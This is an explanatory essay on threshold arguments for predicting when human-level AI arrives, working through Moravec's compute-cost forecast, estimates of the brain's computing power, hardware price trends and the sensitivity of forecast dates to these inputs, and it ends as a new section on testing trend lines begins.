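# Threshold arguments for near-term AI and how well they forecast

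## What a threshold argument claims

A threshold argument is an argument that advanced AI will arrive around the time a measured quantity crosses a stated value. The quantity might be the price of computing, the number of operations used to train a model, the cost of a finished piece of work, or a test score. Researchers have predicted dates for human-level AI this way since at least the 1970s.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an unusually clear threshold argument in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He wrote that machines with human-like performance "will make economic sense only when they cost less than ...", and suggested that this would happen when their "brains" cost about $1,000. By comparing robot vision with the human retina, he estimated that a computer needs 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second, an older measure of computer speed) to do the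 brain's work. He then plotted how many MIPS $1,000 had bought since 1900 and extended the curve, which reached his estimate in the 2020s.

### The five premises

Moravec's reasoning, like any complete argument of this form, rests on five premises.

1. A measured quantity moves steadily. Moravec's quantity was price-performance, meaning the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys. By his reckoning computers doubled in power every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s.
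2. A certain value of the quantity marks human level. For Moravec this was 100 million MIPS for $1,000, which joins an estimate about brains to a judgement about price.
3. The movement continues until it reaches that value. The last machine in Moravec's data, a desktop computer of 1997, delivered 119 MIPS per $1,000, so the curve still had to climb by a factor of about 840,000.
4. Reaching the value is enough, or nearly enough, to make the AI in question possible or affordable. This is the sufficiency premise. Moravec held a version of it: he called computer power "the pacing factor for AI".
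5. Someone then builds it soon. Moravec put his hopes in a commercial robot industry.

Only the premise of steady movement is documented. The others are estimates, forecasts and guesses about what people will do, and any of them can be wrong even if the rest are right.

Take the premise that the movement continues. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what a slowdown would do to a popular measure of AI ability, the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The time horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, and so has the computing behind the models. In their theory the two grow in proportion. If computing then grows only as OpenAI projects, models that complete month-long tasks 80% of the time arrive seven years later than the plain trend line suggests. (The theory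 excludes by construction a burst of progress from better software alone, so it leaves out one way in which the delay could shrink.)

Moravec pointed to the weakness in the sufficiency premise twenty years before his best-known essay. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he expected human-equivalent machines to be available within twenty years for the price of a year's salary, but added that such a computer "must be properly programmed" and that people disagreed about how long the programs would take to write.

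Threshold arguments assume that someone will build the system, and in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) describes how his own expectations about this changed. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble enough computing in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade he saw that no such project was coming, and he hoped instead to use a supercomputer of the kind that weapons laboratories buy. By the mid-1980s that looked unlikely too, so he calculated when a $10,000 machine would be powerful enough, and later when a $1,000 machine would. In the early 2000s several supercomputers passed 10 trillion operations per second, his mid-1980s figure for the whole brain, but none was available for robotics. Moravec had raised his figure tenfold by then, so this doesn't cleanly test whether enough hardware brings AI, but it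 does show that hardware can reach a stated threshold without anyone being in a position to use it for AI.

### Feasible, affordable, built, widely used

A date for "human-level AI" can refer to when it becomes feasible, affordable, built, or widely used, and speakers often switch between these meanings. Human-level AI is feasible when some well-equipped laboratory could build it if it chose to. It is affordable when it costs no more than the human work it would replace. It is built when a working system exists somewhere, and widely used when people use it in ordinary work.

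| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| AI is feasible | Steady movement, a human-level value, continuation to that value, and sufficiency |
| AI is affordable | The same four, with the human-level value stated as a price |
| AI is built | The four for feasibility, plus a builder willing to pay whatever the machine then costs |
| AI is widely used | All five, plus a further premise about buyers, law and the reorganisation of work |

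Read strictly, Moravec's prediction is weaker than anything in the table. He wrote that computers *suitable* for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s, which is a claim about hardware and needs no sufficiency premise. Readers who took it as a date for the robots added that premise themselves.

Computing power can become feasible long before it becomes affordable. In 1978 Moravec expected enough of it "at great cost in a decade" and cheaply by the end of the century. *ai timelines on the precipice*, a recent essay of the same type, projects that the largest supercomputers will reach its chosen brain estimates between 2031 and 2033, but that ordinary machine-learning hardware will take until about 2077.

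Someone may also build a machine before it is affordable. David Villa, who commented on Moravec's 1998 essay, thought twenty million dollars would be a reasonable price just to prove that human-level AI was possible, and that a little more might get the machine past human level and let it improve itself. Moravec replied that it would cost at least hundreds of millions, and that nobody with that much money expected AI to pay it back. They were arguing about funders' motives, which a chart of computer prices doesn't show.

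The step from feasible to widely used causes the most confusion. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. The researchers gave even odds that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and that machines could take over every *occupation* on the same terms by 2116. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and on a natural reading they describe nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers are 69 years apart. One possibility they raise is that some respondents ignored the instruction when asked about occupations and estimated when adoption would happen.

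*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, similarly distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed and when it affects society. In its example, a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Electric power took two to four decades from first adoption to show up in the productivity of American manufacturing. Software can spread faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the electrical precedent suggests that AI's effects may also be delayed, but it doesn't give a firm estimate of the delay.

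### Necessary, sufficient and coincident lines

How well crossing a threshold predicts the date of an outcome depends on how the two are related. The threshold may be necessary for the outcome. In most countries a person has to reach a certain age before driving a car, but reaching that age doesn't by itself make someone a driver. The threshold may be sufficient. Pure water at sea level boils once it reaches 100 °C and heating continues. Or the threshold may only tend to coincide with the outcome. Many children learn to read at about the time they grow to 120 centimetres, so a parent could forecast reading fairly well from a child's height, even though growing taller doesn't cause a child to read.

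If a threshold is necessary for an outcome, the date it is crossed is the earliest the outcome can happen, but the outcome could come any time after that. If a threshold is sufficient, the date is the latest, since the outcome might happen sooner in another way. If the threshold and the outcome merely tend to arrive together, the date is a rough estimate that holds only as long as the link between them does. For example, a height mark on a door frame might predict when children learn to read, but it would stop being useful if their school started teaching reading at four.

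Moravec's sentence about cost is worded as a necessary condition, that such machines make economic sense *only when* they cost less than humans. Taken alone, it supports "not before the 2020s". The forecast "in the 2020s" needs a stronger claim about computing power, which Moravec also made. In *Power and Presence*, a summary of a chapter from his book of the time, Moravec (1998) wrote that growth in computing power paces the arrival of intelligent machines. He had argued similarly since the 1970s, using an analogy from aviation. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) wrote that flight is heartbreakingly hard without enough engine power for the weight, but "with enough power anything will fly", and that the refinements of aerodynamics come most easily after some experience with bad aeroplanes. This analogy treats power as close to sufficient. Włodzisław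 Duch, another commentator on Moravec's 1998 essay, replied that speed is "just one necessary condition" and that the proper structure of an intelligent machine is the other.

Katja Grace, the first author of the survey, had earlier described the range between these positions (Grace 2015). At one end, the brain may run on simple algorithms, and AI follows as soon as someone with enough hardware experiments a little with brain-like software. At the other, the brain may depend on large algorithmic secrets, and no realistic amount of hardware makes up for not knowing them. Most possibilities lie in between. She concluded that the arrival of human-level hardware, meaning hardware that performs as many computations per second as a brain at no more than the cost of a human worker, is "a disproportionately likely time" for human-level AI. This claim is much more modest than the claim that such hardware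 is sufficient, and it can lose support as time passes. If people are sure that human-level hardware has arrived and human-level AI has not followed, they have to reject the view that hardware is nearly all that matters.

Sarma and colleagues take a position near the coincident end on thresholds defined by inputs, such as the computing used to train a model. They note that an input level does not determine what a system can do, and they treat such thresholds as a supplementary rule of thumb for policy.

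### Units and the crossing formula

Most recent forecasts count computing in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and measure speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). MIPS counts instructions of every kind, so a machine's figure depends on its design and on the test program. Anders Sandberg complained about this in his comments on Moravec's essay, and Moravec answered that the test suites he used mostly agree to better than a factor of two. Grace used an empirical conversion to put 100 million MIPS at about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, roughly a third of the figure from counting each instruction as one FLOP. She assumed that computing per dollar grows tenfold about every four years, so the choice of unit moves a date by only about two years.

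Price-performance is then measured in FLOP/s per dollar, and a threshold can use the same unit. AI Impacts, Grace's research group, started from a human who earns about $100 an hour. Hardware that costs the same per hour and runs for three years would cost $2.6 million to buy. On the group's estimates of the brain's computing power, such hardware would be competitive with a human at somewhere between 4 billion and 130 billion FLOP/s per dollar.

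The date of a crossing follows from three numbers. If a quantity has a present value and multiplies by a fixed factor each year, then after *t* years it equals the present value times that factor raised to the power *t*. Setting this equal to the threshold and solving for *t* gives

years to crossing = ln(threshold / present value) / ln(yearly growth factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that the threshold lies a thousandfold above the present value. With doubling every year the growth factor is 2, and the wait is 6.91 / 0.693, or about 10 years. With doubling every two years the factor is the square root of 2, about 1.41, and the wait is 6.91 / 0.347, or about 20 years. These are the two rates on Moravec's chart, whose caption has computing per dollar rising a thousandfold "every 20, now 10, years". The formula works equally well for a falling price, because both logarithms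 then turn negative.

Moravec's 1978 forecast is a threshold argument. He estimated that 10,000 of the day's $10 million supercomputers, running the right program, would match a human, at a total cost of $100 billion. Computing had been getting ten times cheaper every five years. At that rate, the cost would fall by a factor of 10,000, to $10 million, after four tenfold drops, or twenty years.

A threshold argument calculates a date from the growth rate and the ratio of the threshold to the present value, so spending more on computers now brings the date forward. In an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, Moravec imagined a thousand researchers whose machines start at 100 MIPS and need to reach 100 million MIPS, with the cost of computing halving every year. They reach the threshold in year 20. If seven-eighths of them are dismissed and the savings spent on computers for the rest, each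 remaining researcher has eight times the power. That is three doublings, so the hardware is ready in year 17. Moravec left open whether the remaining 125 could handle the extra work. With only ten researchers, each using a supercomputer, there is enough power by year 14, but he thought so few people could not do enough trial and error in that time. The date depends heavily on the assumption that the growth factor stays constant. The formula has no term for discoveries and predicts only when the threshold will be crossed.

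### Surveys and trend lines without a threshold

Expert surveys also produce dates for AI. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone, and the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Some respondents may have reasoned from the price of computing, but their answers don't show their reasoning, so a reader who doubts the resulting date has no premise to examine. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put even odds on machines outdoing humans at every task 34 years out, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put them 17 years out. A threshold argument avoids this problem because the price of computing doesn't depend on the wording of a question, but its date does depend on the threshold chosen. Grace thought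 someone would build a human-level machine once it cost about a million dollars, while Moravec had said $1,000, and that difference alone moves the date by a little over a decade.

Trend extrapolation is closer to a threshold argument. Extending the growth of the time horizon to 2030 gives a task length, which is a forecast of the time horizon only. Whitfill and colleagues go further by choosing a month-long task and estimating when the trend will reach it. This is still not a threshold argument about human-level AI, because their result does not depend on what a system with a one-month horizon could replace. Someone who adds that such a system could do a human researcher's job, and that a laboratory would promptly put it to work, is making a threshold argument and has to defend both claims.

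## How much computing counts as human-level, and at what price

Moravec's threshold, 100 million MIPS for $1,000, combines an amount of computing with a price, and changing either one moves the date when hardware reaches it. If a brain needs ten times as much computing, or if buyers will pay only a tenth as much, hardware must become another ten times cheaper. At the rate Grace (2015) assumed, a tenfold gain every four years, either change delays the crossing by four years.

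*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) collected estimates of how much computing counts as human-level. They run from about 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second, a range that would take 64 years to cross at Grace's rate. AI Impacts (2015) did not find some of these estimates credible, but even the serious ones are decades apart.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers had already learned to program computers to do its job. He reasoned in three steps.

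1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one reports edges or movement in its own patch of the image. The retina therefore makes about a million detections at a time, and it repeats them about ten times a second.
2. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for one such detection. A million detections take 100 million instructions, and ten rounds a second take a billion, which is 1,000 MIPS.
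3. The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS.

Moravec checked the result against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had specialized chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS machine, one thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But Moravec had no independent measurement of that fraction, so this comparison gives his estimate only weak support.

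A computer running at 100 million MIPS could devote 1,000 instructions a second to each of 100 billion neurons. Moravec acknowledged that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. His estimate was for efficient programs that imitate the combined effect of about a thousand neurons without simulating each one.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) re-examines this argument. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to forecast AI. He found that the retina also does things Moravec's estimate left out, such as adapting to changing light, anticipating motion and suppressing vision while the eye jumps from one point to another.

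The third step is also open to dispute, because a retina can be compared with a brain by size, by number of neurons or by number of synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Depending on the comparison, Moravec's figure for the retina scales up to between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ calculations per second, a difference of twelve years at Grace's rate. Anders Sandberg preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so comparing neuron counts underestimates the rest of the brain.

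Newer models of the retina give much higher numbers. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict the pulses that individual retinal cells send, and Carlsmith estimated that two such networks would need 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to cover a whole retina. These figures are at least 10,000 times Moravec's, and they scale up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith gave them little weight because the networks reproduce the exact pulses of each cell, which may be more than vision needs, and because nobody had yet shown that the networks had to be so large. One of them would use about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict the pulses of 2,500 cells that view an image of 50 by 50 pixels. An image classifier can name the main object in much larger colour pictures, ten times a second, with about half that much computing.

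### Counting signals between neurons

Most estimates start from the brain's signals. Neurons send brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which reach other neurons through synapses. Multiplying the number of synapses by the number of spikes each receives per second, and by the number of operations needed to imitate each spike's arrival, gives a figure for the whole brain in operations per second.

Sandberg and Bostrom record an estimate of this kind that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. For the better-known figure of 10¹⁶ in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he scaled up from programs that imitate parts of the brain, as Moravec had done. Carlsmith lists two of these estimates for the whole brain, 10¹⁴ from a program that locates sounds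 and 10¹⁵ from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement. Kurzweil adopted the higher figure of 10¹⁶ as enough to reproduce human intelligence.

Carlsmith counted signals, as Kurzweil had in 1999, but assumed a much lower firing rate. He estimated 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spike per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second. He chose the low rate mainly because of the energy that firing uses. By one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second from every neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. In the simplest model, each spike that reaches a synapse counts as a single addition, which raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a set amount. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 operations per spike, to cover learning and the more complicated behaviour of real synapses, and so reached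 a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Much of the gap between the two counts comes from the firing rate. If each connection in Kurzweil's 1999 estimate did one calculation a second instead of 200, the total would fall to 10¹⁴ calculations a second. At Grace's rate, the crossing would then come about nine years earlier.

An estimate must also include the computing needed to determine when each neuron fires, which depends on how much biological detail matters. Carlsmith calculated this for all 100 billion neurons using several models. A simple model that reproduces many known firing patterns needs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, needs about 10¹⁷. A neural network that researchers trained to imitate a single, very detailed simulated neuron would need about 10²¹ if every neuron had its own copy. Carlsmith suspected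 that even the Hodgkin–Huxley model contains more detail than the brain's tasks require, and several of the experts he consulted agreed. Others thought the question was still open.

They have reason to be cautious. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Neuroscientists cannot yet test which details a model can leave out and still work, even for a nervous system this small.

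Carlsmith also tried three methods that don't depend on counting spikes:

- He compared image classifiers with the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. Different guesses about how much of the cortex such a program replaces gave between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He called the inputs "very made-up" and asked, by way of comparison, what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.
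- He looked for an upper limit in physics. Erasing a bit of information costs a minimum amount of energy, and an ideal computer that ran on the brain's 20 watts could perform only about 10²¹ low-precision operations a second. The limit has a gap, because the brain might do useful work that erases few bits but would take a digital computer many operations to match. Most of the experts he asked thought this unlikely.
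- He briefly considered estimates from the brain's capacity to move information around. AI Impacts had one that came to between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. These are one careful person's judgements. The two figures differ by six factors of ten, which is 24 years at Grace's rate.

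### Matching the brain's work or copying the brain

Carlsmith asked how much computing would be enough to do the brain's tasks by any method. He compared this with planning a brick bridge when the only bridge to study is an old one. The builder can count the old bridge's bricks to learn how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, even if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do the brain's tasks, a better program might need less, so human-level AI could arrive before that much computing becomes affordable.

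Sandberg and Bostrom had a stricter goal, which was to find out when a computer could run an emulation, a software copy of a particular brain faithful enough to behave as the original would. The amount of computing depends on how much of the biology the copy has to include. They set out eleven levels of detail, and participants at a 2007 workshop in Oxford thought the necessary level lay somewhere between the first and last of these three.

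| Level of detail | What the computer tracks | FLOP/s | Earliest year for $1 million, supercomputer trend | Earliest year for $1 million, ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Electrical activity in 10¹⁵ small sections of neurons | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | 100 chemicals in each of 10¹⁶ sections | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

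Sandberg and Bostrom remarked that a tenfold error in complexity adds only about five years, so exact numbers are unnecessary. That is fair for one tenfold error, but the workshop's range covers seven factors of ten. By their own dates, that range spans 25 years on the supercomputer trend and 45 on the trend for ordinary computers. They also made a small slip, noticed by Carlsmith, in the figure for the spiking network, which doesn't follow from its inputs. Multiplying 10¹⁵ connections by 10 operations each and 1,000 updates a second gives 10¹⁹ operations a second. Correcting the figure would delay the first row by about four or six years, depending on the trend.

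The estimated dates depend as much on the budget as on the level of detail. For an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, with $1 billion to spend, the supercomputer dates come 11 years earlier and the others 19 years earlier.

An emulation threshold measures something different from Moravec's. A program can recognise faces or write a letter without tracking the chemistry of neurons, so 10²⁵ FLOP/s is a poor guide to when AI could do a person's job. It would be the right kind of figure for someone who expected engineers to reach AI only by copying a brain.

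### All human brains together

Kurzweil set two thresholds. The first was 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his figure for one human brain, and he expected a machine to pass for a human in conversation by 2029. The second was for the "singularity", a profound and disruptive transformation of human capability, and it equaled the capacity of all living human brains combined. He put that total at 10²⁶ calculations per second, or ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each.

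AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how Kurzweil got from this total to a date. He projected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing. At that price, each year's new machines would perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as all living people. Kurzweil did not think this was enough. He chose 2045 because he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, which would make a year's production a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence.

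It's hard to see why the threshold should be a billion times human intelligence rather than one or a thousand times. AI Impacts points out that the figure might serve as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened, but that the argument gives no reason why the events of the early 2030s wouldn't be disruptive enough. The argument also compares all living brains with only one year's production of computers, when it should include the machines already in use. AI Impacts considers this a minor gap because hardware lasts only a few years.

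The extra factor of a billion adds little time to Kurzweil's forecast because he expects hardware to improve very quickly. Between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, he has the computing power that $1,000 buys growing tenfold roughly every year and a half. At Grace's rate of tenfold every four years, the same billionfold increase would take 36 years and end in the late 2060s.

### What a brain cost in 2015

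To compare these estimates, Grace converted them into hourly costs. She estimated that in 2015 one FLOP/s cost about $10⁻¹³ an hour, so 10¹³ FLOP/s cost about a dollar an hour. She then asked when the computing power in each estimate would cost the same as a person who earns $100 an hour, if prices kept falling tenfold every four years.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 | Year when the cost is $100 an hour |
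|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 |

A brain's worth of computing thus cost between $3 an hour and $1 trillion an hour, and the date when the price would cross the threshold lay somewhere in what Grace called "a half-century long haze". Carlsmith's best guess five years later was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which at Grace's prices cost exactly the threshold of $100 an hour in 2015.

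All five rows use the same hardware prices and rate of improvement, so the 46-year spread comes entirely from disagreement about how much computing matches the brain, and better data on computer prices would not have narrowed it.

A different measure of computing gives a much narrower range. Besides doing arithmetic, a computer has to move information between its parts. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* priced the brain by this capacity, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS), or how fast a machine can follow the links in a network. In 2015, hardware to match a brain's TEPS cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. If that price also fell tenfold every four years, as AI Impacts assumed, it would reach $100 an hour between about 2022 and 2028. The narrow range may make the estimate look more certain than it is, since it comes from one group's calculation rather than several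 people's rival theories of the brain. Still, by this measure Moravec's estimate of $3 an hour looks much too low.

### A thousand dollars or a million

Moravec forecast affordable human-level hardware in the 2020s, but in the table, hardware matching his estimate of the brain's computing power reaches $100 an hour in 2009. The forecast and the table agree closely on the price of computing. For 2015, Moravec's chart implied about $1 per billion FLOP/s, after conversion, and Grace's figure was $3. The dates differ because the two make different assumptions about how much someone would pay for human-level hardware.

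Moravec argued that human-level computing would have to be cheap before people used it for AI, because expensive computers had more valuable uses. The supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and were within a factor of 100 of his estimate of human-level computing power, but he thought nobody would use one for work that any human can do when it could solve scientific problems that nothing else could solve.

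Grace reasoned from wages that a computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker earning about $50 an hour should be worth about $1 million. (Running day and night, it would do about 26,000 hours of work, worth $1.3 million.) By the same reasoning, a $1,000 brain would be priced far below its value. Even if it worked only 40 hours a week, it would cost 16 cents an hour over its life and could earn several hundred times as much. Grace acknowledged that a working machine has costs besides its "brain", but did not think they were enough to close the gap. She also wrote that she did not understand Moravec's position well.

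Her figure is better for estimating when AI could compete with a worker. Moravec's point about supercomputers explains why nobody would have tied up a rare machine in 1998, but a firm that can earn $50 an hour from a computer has no reason to wait until it costs $1,000. His price makes more sense for a household robot, where the buyer wants an appliance and isn't replacing a salary. The two prices differ by a factor of 1,000, or about twelve years.

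Smaller decisions about the price also shift the date. A machine that works 40 hours a week instead of around the clock has to recover its cost in about a quarter of the working hours, so a buyer would pay less for it, which delays the crossing by two and a half years. Comparing the machine with a worker who earns $10 an hour instead of $100 delays the crossing by four years.

### The hourly cost at recent prices

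The same calculation works with the chips that now run AI. A recent essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that a human emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, at a cost of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. This implies a rental price of about $2 an hour per chip. The costs below are approximate because that price is a round figure from a larger estimate, not a market quotation. At $3 an hour, they would all be 50% higher.

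An H100's speed depends on how many binary digits, or bits, it uses to store each number. Nvidia rates the chip at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, 10¹⁵ with 16-bit numbers and 7 × 10¹³ with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

| Computing for one brain | Cost per hour, 8-bit | Cost per hour, 16-bit | Cost per hour, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (Moravec, counting one instruction as one FLOP) | $0.10 | $0.20 | $3 |
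| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (Carlsmith's best guess) | $1 | $2 | $30 |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s (Kurzweil) | $10 | $20 | $300 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network) | $1,000 | $2,000 | $30,000 |

The 8-bit column is the natural one for Carlsmith's estimate. He guessed that 8 bits would be adequate because studies put the precision of a synapse's strength at around five bits or less, and that of a neuron's voltage at six or seven. In this column, the first three brains cost far less than a person on $100 an hour, and the fourth costs ten times as much as the person. With 32-bit numbers, every brain costs about thirty times more, and Kurzweil's becomes more expensive than the person. At Grace's rate of improvement, using 32 bits instead of 8 delays the date when a brain becomes as cheap as the person by about six years.

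Whether hardware is cheap enough still depends on which of the two price thresholds is used. At $1 an hour, running Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for three years costs about $26,000, which is a small fraction of Grace's $1 million but 26 times Moravec's $1,000.

All these costs are correct only if the chips run at full speed, which they rarely do in real programs, and if the brain's work requires nothing but arithmetic. Carlsmith assumed that the computer also has enough memory and can move data quickly enough, and he warned that FLOP/s alone can't establish that a particular machine could match a brain. Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, or one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. If a program needed all of the brain's memory to be immediately accessible, it would need 1,250 chips and cost $2,500 an hour, even though a single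 chip could do the arithmetic. If it could keep most of that memory on cheap disks, or do without it, the cost would fall back towards $1 an hour.

Emulating a brain would still be expensive on any of these assumptions. Even at the essay's top emulation speed, five times that of a living brain, an hour of one person's thinking would cost $4,000 to $16,000.

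## From a trend line to a date

Errors in the threshold and in the growth rate both shift the date that the crossing formula gives, but in different ways.

### Errors in the threshold and errors in the growth rate

A given percentage error in the threshold moves the date by the same number of years whether the crossing is near or far. Carlsmith's range for the brain spans four orders of magnitude. At Grace's rate of a tenfold improvement every four years, the possible dates span 16 years. If a tenfold improvement takes 10 to 16 years, they span 40 to 64 years.

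The faster the growth, therefore, the less a given error shifts the forecast date. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) attacks forecasts of this kind in a dialogue, where an imaginary Moravec argues that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift his date by only about seven years. This is correct if computing power doubles every year, because a factor of 100 is between six and seven doublings. If a tenfold gain takes 16 years, the same two errors shift the date by 32 years.

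An error in the growth rate matters more the further away the threshold is. Suppose a forecaster thinks a tenfold improvement takes four years, but it actually takes 16. The forecast is 12 years too early if the threshold is a factor of 10 away, and 48 years too early if it is a factor of 10,000 away.

Published growth rates differ by nearly this much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared its own analysis of prices for graphics processors (GPUs, the kind of chip that runs most AI) with earlier results. In an AI Impacts series for ordinary processors, performance per dollar improved tenfold in 7.7 years. A 2019 study by Asya Bergal found that a tenfold improvement took 14.7 years. More recently, Epoch AI estimated that performance per dollar rose 49% a year for AI chips sold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, which is a tenfold gain in 5.8 years (90% confidence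 interval roughly 4.5 to 7.5 years).

The improvement was uneven even within those three years. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecaster would have expected a tenfold gain to take 40 years by extending the earlier trend, but a little over three by extending the later one.

### A calculation from 2017

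AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) shows how these errors combine. It uses a range for each input:

- Human-level hardware performs 4 billion to 130 billion FLOP/s per dollar. This is the threshold.
- Cheap hardware in 2017 performed 0.3 billion to 30 billion FLOP/s per dollar.
- Price-performance multiplies by 1.16 to 1.78 each year. The slow end reflects recent years, when a tenfold fall in price was taking 10 to 16 years, and the fast end reflects the longer-term rate of tenfold every four years.

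AI Impacts divided each threshold by present performance and applied the crossing formula, which gave dates from 2003 to 2058, or from 14 years before the estimate to 41 years after it. The earliest date combines the lowest threshold with the best hardware, which had already passed it by a factor of 7.5. The latest combines the highest threshold with the worst hardware, which still had to improve by a factor of 433.

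Both ends of the range use the slow growth rate. Slow growth puts a past crossing further back and a future crossing further ahead, so this makes the range as wide as possible. The fast rate would make it much narrower.

| Inputs | Growth factor 1.16 | Growth factor 1.78 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest threshold, best hardware | 14 years before 2017 | 3.5 years before 2017 |
| Highest threshold, worst hardware | 41 years after 2017 | 10.5 years after 2017 |

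With fast growth, even the most demanding combination crosses the threshold in about 2028. The choice of growth rate alone accounts for 30 of the 41 years. The slow rate is also a strange choice for the early end, because we can look up hardware prices from before 2017 instead of assuming a growth rate.

The extremes of three ranges seldom occur together, so AI Impacts repeated the calculation with a probability distribution for each input. This gave a range from 14 years ago to 22 years ahead. A much wider set of brain estimates gave a range from 31 years ago to 99 years ahead. AI Impacts weighted the narrower set 60% and the wider set 40%. It estimated a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would arrive later, but said it was not confident in these figures.

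In the narrower version, which relies on a single method of measuring the brain, hardware is a larger source of doubt than the brain. The threshold varies by a factor of about 33, while the performance of hardware already on sale varies by a factor of 100, because a dollar buys very different amounts of computing depending on the chip and the kind of arithmetic.

In Epoch AI's data, the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 90 billion 16-bit operations per second, two thirds of AI Impacts' highest threshold. If that figure grows 49% a year, it will reach the threshold around the end of 2026. But in the same data, an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000 performs only about 2.7 billion ordinary 32-bit operations per second per dollar, which is below the lowest threshold. This comparison exaggerates the gap because an H100 is a poor buy for 32-bit work. Still, a forecaster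 who doesn't state the kind of arithmetic can place the same threshold in the past or the future.

### Testing trend lines on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), two researchers at the University of Oxford, studied how far ahead a price trend can be extended. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, they made thousands of forecasts from old data and checked them against what happened next.

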